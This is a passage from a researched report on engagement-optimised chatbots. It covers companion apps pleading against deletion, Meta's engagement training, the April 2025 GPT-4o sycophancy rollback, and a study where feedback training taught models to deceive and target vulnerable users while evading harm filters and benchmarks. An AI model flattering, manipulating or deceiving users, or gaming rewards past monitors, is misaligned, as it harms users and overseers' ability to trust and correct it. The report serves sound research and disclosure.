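Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative message. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 42.8% of participants were polite about it. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Chai's simplest label would count a chatbot's plea as engaging even if the user answered "sorry, I really have to go", because the user wrote back.

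In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In another, 1,137 people read an exchange from a fictional app and said how they would react. Messages that were needy or described restraining the user made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The promise of one more thing did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A company that waits for complaints or cancellations could therefore miss the tactic that holds people longest. However, the participants were paid, had no history with the chatbot, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so these experiments can't show how people respond to a companion they have known for months.

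These studies also can't show that training causes companion apps to plead with users. The app tests measured only behaviour, and in the experiments the researchers wrote the manipulative messages into the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. The companion app Flourish didn't use such messages, but it also differs from the other apps in its purpose and business model. Of the five apps that did use these tactics, Chai, which had published its method of selecting for engagement, had the lowest rate. This weakens the case for a simple link between engagement optimisation and pleading, but it doesn't rule out that Chai's method encourages pleading, because its chatbot may have changed a lot since 2023.

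The characters that companions play may partly explain why some resist being left. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. When one woman tried to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had created the companion and based it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the character's instructions, which would make it instructed influence. A farewell conversation made another woman reconsider deleting her app. Chen and Hiniker attribute such behaviour to design for profit, but their interviews can't establish its cause. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes public reports of companions citing shared experiences to argue against deletion. Yang suggests that the accumulated history of a relationship may produce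 this behaviour, though companies' interest in keeping users may also contribute.

Researchers could separate these causes by comparing chatbots that differ only in whether they were optimised for engagement. Chai's A/B tests made this comparison, but the paper doesn't report how either version responded to goodbyes.

### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Meta has since published a more detailed account than Chai's, covering the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states that the goal was to improve the breadth and depth of user engagement. Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters during a test week, and depth measures how much use there is among people who use them at all. The report doesn't specify whether depth counts messages, minutes or something else. Seven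 of eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Meta's main reward came from a reward model trained on annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or tap a thumbs-up. It used these predictions to help rank candidate replies, and the best candidates became training examples for the next version. This goes further than Chai's method because the selection changes the chatbot itself. But Meta decided against using the predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could learn to exploit them. Thumbs-ups, like the hearts in Meta's earlier test, often came at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

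Even the main reward could be a poor guide to engagement. A reward model scored one version's replies to user prompts above the previous version's about 71% of the time, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. Meta then decided to keep this win rate below 65% in later versions. The limit helps ensure that a higher score means more engagement, but not that more engagement is good for users. The report also covers safety checks, needless refusals and preachy replies, but none of its measures is based on asking users whether they were glad of the extra time.

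Nie and colleagues, who work for a competitor, describe the methods of Character.AI and Replika as opaque. An outside audit, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), also found that companion apps inform users poorly. The researchers tested Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025 and found 87 instances of missing, unclear, delayed, false or misleading information, 26 of them in Replika. Much of this concerned prices and features. HiWaifu's payment terms stated that subscribers would help improve its language models, but left it unclear what happened with people who didn't subscribe. When the researchers told Nomi's chatbot that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply.

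### Whether users consented

Users of these apps had little chance to consent to the influence. Irvine and colleagues describe no notice telling Chai's users that a reward model was choosing replies to keep them talking. Meta's report came out almost a year after the last test it describes, so the people tested couldn't have learned the goal from it. EU law now requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, as News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* reports, but this disclosure doesn't reveal what the company selects replies for. Most people could understand a notice like "we choose the replies most likely to keep you chatting", but they wouldn't know from it whether to expect better stories or pleas to stay. Chai gave a comparison group a version without the reward model, but it assigned people at random instead of letting them choose. Users could withdraw by closing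 the app, though on some apps saying goodbye could prompt a plea to stay. Rauh and colleagues also found that four of the five apps they tested were unclear about how to unsubscribe. Continuing to chat isn't acceptance either, because these companies chose replies to keep people chatting.

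## The April 2025 ChatGPT update trained partly on thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI says it did not intend this influence on users, whereas Chai and Meta selected replies to get people to chat more. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and a longer account on 2 May.

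### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By its count, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that Friday that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that it was calling them geniuses, and when one asked as a joke about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports Altman's post and the complaints. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

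Late on Sunday night, OpenAI tried to limit the influence the model had learned in training by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later said that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than further training does. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

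OpenAI described the restored March version as more balanced, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included the March version. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters don't link these cases to the April update, which was the default for only a few days.

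### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that in combination they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said user feedback likely amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it does so generally.

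An invented example shows how changes that look tolerable separately can do this. It uses the earlier formula with β at 10, and a starting model that gives Nora the accurate reply and the flattering one equally often. If the primary signal scores the accurate reply 0.2 higher, the trained model flatters her 12% of the time. Two new signals are then added, each of which scores the flattering reply 0.15 higher after weighting. With only one of them, the accurate reply is still 0.05 ahead, and the model flatters her 38% of the time. With both, the flattering reply is 0.1 ahead and the rate rises to 73%, although the primary signal hasn't changed.

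In its first account, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its second account, OpenAI blamed several changes. Neither account gives the weights assigned to the training signals or compares versions trained with and without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

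If the March version was already sycophantic, the new thumbs-up signal can't fully explain the sycophancy, and other user feedback may have contributed. According to a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Prerelease versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so the training seems to have made the model more popular but not much more capable.

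### Why the review missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, has experienced staff try it out, checks its safety, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The April update's results on the fixed tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published model guidelines discouraged it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

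The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, a good result on that measure showed mainly that the training had worked. A model that had learned to flatter users would easily pass the test. Four employees told the Times that users in the test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return each day.

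OpenAI says that some staff who tried the model felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but that nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and that staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI still released the model because the test users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

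Test users liked the model, but others mocked it within days. People who complain online aren't a random sample of users, so most users may have enjoyed the praise or not noticed it. Users may also tire of repeated praise, which would fit OpenAI's remark that it had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also said it would:

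- give more weight to testers' judgement and add an opt-in trial phase for interested users
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback
- let users choose between several default personalities.

The GPT-5 system card, published that August, reported a fall in sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are large reductions, but the card doesn't give the underlying rates. It also doesn't define the behaviour it counted, so it isn't clear which kind of sycophancy fell.

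OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward signal. This addresses the cause more directly than a system prompt, but *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a blog post on the release, warns that in the long run a model trained this way may learn to flatter people without their noticing. A grader can penalise only the flattery it recognises. The post concedes that making obvious sycophancy subtler is an improvement in the short term, and it offers no evidence that GPT-5 flatters people covertly.

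In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. It reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. It has also become more open about updates. In 2026 it published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a separate safety document for a ChatGPT update, which it had not done for the April 2025 update.

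*GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that the promised choice of personalities arrived with GPT-5, which offered four new ones. Whether OpenAI now gives long-term satisfaction more weight is less clear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people returning to ChatGPT shows it is useful, but the April version had also done well on daily return.

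### What sycophantic replies do to people's judgement

OpenAI's accounts describe how the model behaved but don't measure its effect on users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how sycophantic replies affect people in a dispute. They first gave 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

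They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the participant's actions and another to be critical. The endorsing version did so about as often as commercial models do. Participants then rated themselves and the replies on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated difference, in points, between endorsing and critical replies.

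| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

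Endorsing replies also increased trust in the adviser's competence and integrity. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. One possible reason is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

The experiments had no neutral version, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effect of being told you were right with the effect of being told you were wrong. In the live chats, nobody else had judged the conflict, so some participants who became more confident may have been right. The researchers measured people's intentions after one session and did not check later whether they made up. Still, the effect on judgement appeared in all three experiments, and a short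 conversation was enough to produce it.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies and others that an AI had, although AI had written all of them. People who thought they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less and rated it lower, but the reply changed their judgement about as much as it did for the others, so identity disclosure did little to protect them. The researchers didn't test a warning that the adviser tends to take the user's side, which would have been closer to intent disclosure.

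### Why liking a reply is not accepting its influence

Participants liked the endorsing replies, but this doesn't show that they agreed to become surer of themselves. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they seem to have thought they were getting an independent opinion. Someone who asks for an independent opinion hasn't given permission for one biased in her favor, by Millum and Bromwich's test of shared understanding.

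Her high rating doesn't supply the missing permission, because, as with a heart tapped after flattery, the influence helped to produce it.

A reporter for Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT called their outline material "amazing" and "a game-changer" during this period. The praise felt good until the reporter began to wonder whether the chatbot would ever say that an idea was second-rate. If the reporter had given a thumbs-up before that doubt arose, it would have counted as approval in training, and the doubt would not have been recorded unless the reporter had gone back to change the rating.

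### What users notice and how they explain it

People can easily miss flattery because they expect chatbots to be nice. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed eleven pairs of chatbot replies to 34 people aged 18 to 29. One reply in each pair used a manipulative tactic. Without revealing this, the researchers asked whether either reply seemed manipulative. Only half noticed the exaggerated praise in a reply that guessed the user's IQ, while 31 of the 34 noticed unrequested product recommendations. One participant would have assumed the AI was right to place them in the top 1 or 2% of people.

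In another scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise heart-warming but felt deceived after reading the alternative reply, which urged the user to talk to a doctor. Most ChatGPT users see only one reply at a time, so they can rarely compare replies this way.

Participants who recognised a tactic still preferred the manipulative reply 18.4% of the time across all the scenarios, and 8 out of 25 times for flattery. One said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The paper also reports that only 17 people noticed the flattery, which is inconsistent with the count of 25, so these shares are rough. But they suggest that some people knowingly prefer flattery, at least when choosing between two replies on a screen.

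*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts from July to December 2025, after the April incident, and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested ChatGPT by giving it deliberately weak business ideas, pretending to be someone else, or putting the same question to another chatbot. Others noticed that its answer changed with the wording of their question. These tests take effort, and users must already be somewhat suspicious to try them. The tests can also mislead. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and complained only about versions after May.

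Some users blamed the flattery on training with human ratings, which is close to OpenAI's own account, and others thought the model had learned to please people from human writing. Many believed OpenAI had done it deliberately to keep people using the product. One pointed to an instruction in an earlier system prompt to match the user's "vibe", which would mean at least some of the flattery came from instructions. Some blamed users for rewarding agreement. Users can't tell which explanation is right without OpenAI's training data and weights.

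Once users noticed the flattery, some wrote instructions asking for criticism, some skipped the compliments, and others switched to another chatbot. One user had been sure that a project would succeed, but gave it up after learning that the praise behind this confidence was unreliable. Telling people about flattery afterwards can therefore hurt them too, which is a reason to tell them earlier. These accounts come from people who noticed the flattery and chose to write about it, so we can't tell from them how many others never noticed.

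### Users who want a warm chatbot

Some people want the behaviour that others complain about. In the discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation described ChatGPT's validation as valuable support, and some credited it with saving their lives. One compared it to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy. By the researchers' rough word counts, positive and negative discussion were about equally common, at around 10% each. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users found the new model cold and felt that they had lost a friend.

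Removing all warmth to protect these users would override a preference that many of them can explain well. Someone who wants encouragement to get through a bad week, and knows that a chatbot will give it, can accept that influence, as Nora did when she picked the encouraging setting. But she needs to know whether the chatbot will only be kind or will also tell her she is right. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how participants judged the conflict, whereas endorsing their actions had a large effect. A chatbot could therefore be kind to someone and still tell her that she owes her sister an apology.

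Developers may find it hard to train a model to be warm without also making it sycophantic. Shi and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially with users who expressed vulnerability. A label like "friendly" doesn't show users how often a personality agrees with people who are wrong. A menu of personalities gives users a real choice only if the company has measured this for each one and tells users the results.

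### Whether users consented

Users could not have consented to the April update's flattery, because OpenAI did not tell them about it. OpenAI admits that it didn't proactively announce the update, which it expected to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail. On the day the release finished, Altman posted that the model's personality had improved, but he did not warn users about unearned praise. OpenAI may not have known how sycophantic the model was, but it knew about the new reward signal and its testers' unease, and could have disclosed both. Users could write instructions asking for frank answers, but they had to notice the problem first, and neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions an option to keep the previous version. They could also stop using ChatGPT, and their complaints helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update. The thumbs-ups don't establish consent either, because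 a user who gave one was rating a single reply, not agreeing to a model that would flatter her and millions of other people.

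## A simulated test of training on user feedback

Outsiders can't separate the effect of thumbs ratings from that of OpenAI's other changes in April 2025, but an experiment can isolate the effect of training on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a well-behaved chatbot to win approval from simulated users. It learned to encourage drug use and theft, and to lie about failed bookings. When only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and behave normally with everyone else.

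The main model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even in 2024 and is now old. The researchers also saw harmful behaviour emerge in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is about three times the size of the Llama model. Later studies with other models and training methods have reproduced only part of the result, and their other findings complicate the picture.

### The training loop

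Each round of training had four steps.

1. The model talked to simulated users. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 130,000 opening situations, and none appeared twice in the same run.
2. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view, following a short description of what that user liked.
3. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. Out of 160 conversations, that leaves ten of each.
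4. They updated the model on these labels with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), then started again with the updated model.

Many training methods need two replies to the same prompt, but chatbot users usually see and rate only one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a model on single replies labelled good or bad, making the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Its formula draws on psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

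The starting model already had safety training, and its replies were almost entirely unproblematic, apart from some advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. This was not guaranteed, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce. A simpler method, which only imitates the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but more slowly.

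### What the model learned in four settings

| Setting | The simulated user | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger, and is tempted to give in to it | Encouraged the behaviour and left out its dangers |
| Booking help | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claimed success, talked the user out of booking, or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong |
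| Advice on risky actions | Is unsure about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Left out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Asks about an issue in a way that reveals a political leaning | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem says she is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. She wants someone to tell her it's okay. The trained model calls the plan clever, describes the theft as borrowing, and advises her on hiding it from her colleagues. The reply is both sycophantic and deceptive about what she is planning.

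In the advice setting, the chatbot could get more reward by changing what users did, as well as by pleasing them. A second model estimated how likely the user was to take the risky step, and the simulation then decided by chance whether they did. Users who went ahead reported a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the chatbot's later replies. In the political setting, the chatbot often agreed with users even before training, so there was less room for change.

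### How the model targeted a small minority

In the first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. That assumption is reasonable for booking help, where users can't see that the booking failed, but not for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. The users they call "gameable" gave high ratings when the chatbot approved of behavior such as overspending, while the others gave high ratings when it told them to stop.

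The model also saw notes about each user, which stood in for a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot's advice, while the notes on other users suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice. In a test on one imaginary user with a drug addiction, changing only the character traits in the notes switched the model from discouraging a relapse to urging one.

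Average ratings would barely reveal that a model encourages only the users who rate encouragement highly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 users in 100 rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the other 98 rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. The average rating would be 2.14 if the model encouraged everyone and 7.92 if it gave everyone sound advice. Giving each group what it prefers would produce the highest possible average, 8.02, which is only 0.1 points higher than sound advice for all.

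Training can pick up such a small gain because it uses the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. Out of 160 conversations, about three would involve gameable users. If the model gives them sound advice, their ratings of 4 fall among the ten lowest, and training makes that advice less likely for people like them. If the model happens to encourage one of them, the resulting rating of 9 ranks at the top.

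In a forum post of the same title, the researchers add that the share of gameable users barely affected how harmfully the model treated them. They suggest that the number of examples matters more than the percentage, just as a model doesn't need 5% of its training data to be about Paris to learn about Paris. If so, a popular chatbot could learn to target a group far smaller than 2%, because it would still have many such users.

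### The cues it used

Notes describing a user as gullible make targeting easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time making half the users gameable. When they removed the notes but left fairly clear hints in the user's message, the model learned even faster. When the hints were hard to spot, the model had difficulty telling the groups apart after one message but could do so after two.

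The researchers then gave both groups identical openings, so the model could distinguish them only by their responses. The model made more mistakes: 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. It can therefore harm people who would have preferred sound advice when it misjudges them.

In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that calling a user gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful at first, so it produced the rewarded replies less often.

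Any trait that correlates with generous ratings can therefore serve as a cue, even if it is unrelated to vulnerability. Training on paid raters' judgements carries less of this risk because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its response, but it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using published collections of good and bad replies. This helped little, even when those collections made up 75% of the training data.

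The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked reliably, and it failed in two ways.

In therapy-style conversations, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies. Late in training it rejected almost all of the conversations, yet the model still became harmful. Among the replies that passed, slightly more encouraging ones had earned higher ratings, and the model seems to have extended that pattern to replies much worse than any it had trained on. Removing every clearly harmful example may therefore not be enough if the remaining ones still train the model towards harm. The same judge could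 have blocked most of these replies before they reached users, so filtering a chatbot's output may work better here than filtering its training data.

In booking help, the judge caught the lies, and the model switched to discouraging users from booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted film festival tickets. The chatbot replied that watching subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. A user would eventually discover a false booking but might never suspect this advice. The judge didn't flag the advice, even though it was shown the failed booking and instructed to look for hidden errors. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole because the incentive remains after each fix and can produce subtler behavior.

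### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers gave the trained models two published sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. The other checks whether it praises a poem, argument or solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test has the model finish incomplete sentences and scores the results for offensive language.

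Training often left these scores unchanged even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data made the therapy model score better on the tests without making it much safer for the users it targeted.

The tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. A quiz question gives no sign that the person asking depends on the chatbot, so the model answers as it would for most people. A reader of the forum post suggested adding the gameable users' character traits to the test prompts. One of the researchers expected this to produce much worse scores, but the method works only if testers know which traits to add, and few would think to include a user's favourite colour. The tests also measure different behaviour, since a model can refuse to agree with a wrong quiz answer and still encourage someone to drink.

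The harmful behaviour also appeared in situations that weren't used in training. A model trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings, although it had never been trained on bookings. If the behaviour had appeared only in the training situations, that might have explained the good scores.

### What the models wrote about their reasons

To see how a trained therapy model explained itself, the researchers told it to write in a hidden scratchpad before replying, stating its goals and repeatedly asking why it had them. The model almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. According to the notes in one case, thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the user painfully. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it, and the reasoning behind another included the line "The doctors are wrong, and I am right."

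Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. The training did not involve scratchpads, so training on ratings alone changed what the model wrote in them. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) likewise reports that models' written reasoning shifted during training towards justifying what was rewarded.

In rare cases, the scratchpad mentioned exploiting the user's vulnerability. That doesn't prove the model had a plan, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced its reply, and the instructions pushed it to name deep motives. The justifications matter more in practice, because a company or a worried user who asks a chatbot why it gave some advice may get a caring explanation.

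### What later studies repeated and challenged

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three of the same settings, leaving out booking help. Half of their simulated users were gameable. Selective harm appeared again, but depended on the model and the setting. In therapy-style talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Larger models exploited them more in advice on risky actions (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

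To find out why, they changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Calling the chatbot a therapist was enough to break the link between model size and harm. The results came close to the therapy pattern only after they also stated the users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem better at heeding explicit warning signs, but also at noticing and exploiting subtle ones, such as a message that hints at wanting approval. Using a larger model therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem.

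Their results also suggest that safety training protects more than the original study implied. Two models without safety training became about as harmful in therapy-style conversations as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harm. Eshuijs and colleagues used a training method called GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt and can reinforce a harmful reply only if one appears among them. The earlier study by Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from a much larger pool of conversations, so a single rare harmful reply could have more influence, which may be why they found harm so consistently.

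A developer can't easily tell beforehand which models will resist. Three models of different sizes initially treated the two groups the same, but one later became more exploitative than much smaller models. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues checked didn't predict the outcome either.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used newer models from the Qwen3 family and a different objective. The models played prosecutors in historical criminal trials, and training rewarded them for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabricated claims easy to identify. Against stubborn jurors, training raised the number of these claims from about one per trial to more than six. The models couldn't always recognise their own fabrications, so some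 may have been mistakes that training rewarded rather than deliberate lies.

Wei and colleagues had more success with remedies. They got the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean examples, and a penalty in the reward for bad strategies. But a judge can check a prosecutor's claims against a list of evidence, and no such list exists for a conversation about someone's drinking. Neither study trained models larger than 14 billion parameters, so neither shows how today's strongest models would respond. Research on this kind of targeting continues with *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), which covers how to measure and detect it.

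### Would this happen with real users?

The users were simulated, and the rating model had instructions about what they liked. Williams and colleagues reply that the same problem could arise even if only a small minority of real users behaved this way. People may reward agreement, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or fail to see what the chatbot has done. A few may deliberately reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct. They didn't run their own experiment on real users, because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

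Evidence from real conversations has since made their assumption more plausible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief that others were persecuting them. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

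So some users approve of replies that could harm them. However, the study measured potential rather than actual harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. It also doesn't show that the ratings come from vulnerable people, which a model would need in order to target them.

A more serious objection is that the researchers designed some settings to reward harm. The booking tool always failed, and taking a risk always turned out well for the user. The booking chatbot's instructions also said that users wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. This makes it harder to tell trained influence from instructed influence, although the same instructions forbade giving out ticket details after a failure. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate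 how often it does.

Manipulation was one of several ways to get higher ratings, at least in the later version of the experiment. Eshuijs and colleagues found that asking the user questions raised ratings in both advice settings, while referring the user to a professional lowered them. A model could therefore get higher ratings from gameable users without encouraging anything harmful, and larger models in the therapy setting often did.

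Commercial developers also combine many signals, as OpenAI did in the April 2025 update, and a safety signal might cancel out the incentive to please. The failure of added safety data partly answers this objection, because it shows that good examples from other conversations may not change behaviour in the conversations where the problem arises. Meta's experiment with heart reactions had a similar gap. Han and colleagues applied the safety score to prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and the predicted-hearts score to ordinary conversations, so the safety score didn't directly check the replies that were being scored for hearts. The hearts model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, and safety scores fell in both versions trained on it.

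A general quality score may not catch the harm that user ratings miss. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to distort the user's judgement. A signal that detects harm in highly rated conversations should work better, as the penalty in the prosecutor experiment did. The original study shows what a model can learn from user approval when few other training signals counteract it, so it is a poor guide to how often commercial chatbots behave this way.

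### What targeting means for consent

Suppose Nora has used a chatbot for a year and found its advice frank. She recommends it to a lonely friend who tends to do what it tells him. If training has taught the chatbot to treat such people differently, her honest recommendation misleads him, because she has never seen how it treats people like him. Reviews and surveys of typical users would mislead him in the same way.

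Public complaints would also be a weaker safeguard against targeted encouragement than they were against the flattery of April 2025, which they helped to end. Targeted encouragement goes to the people most likely to welcome it, while those who would object get sound advice and have nothing to report.

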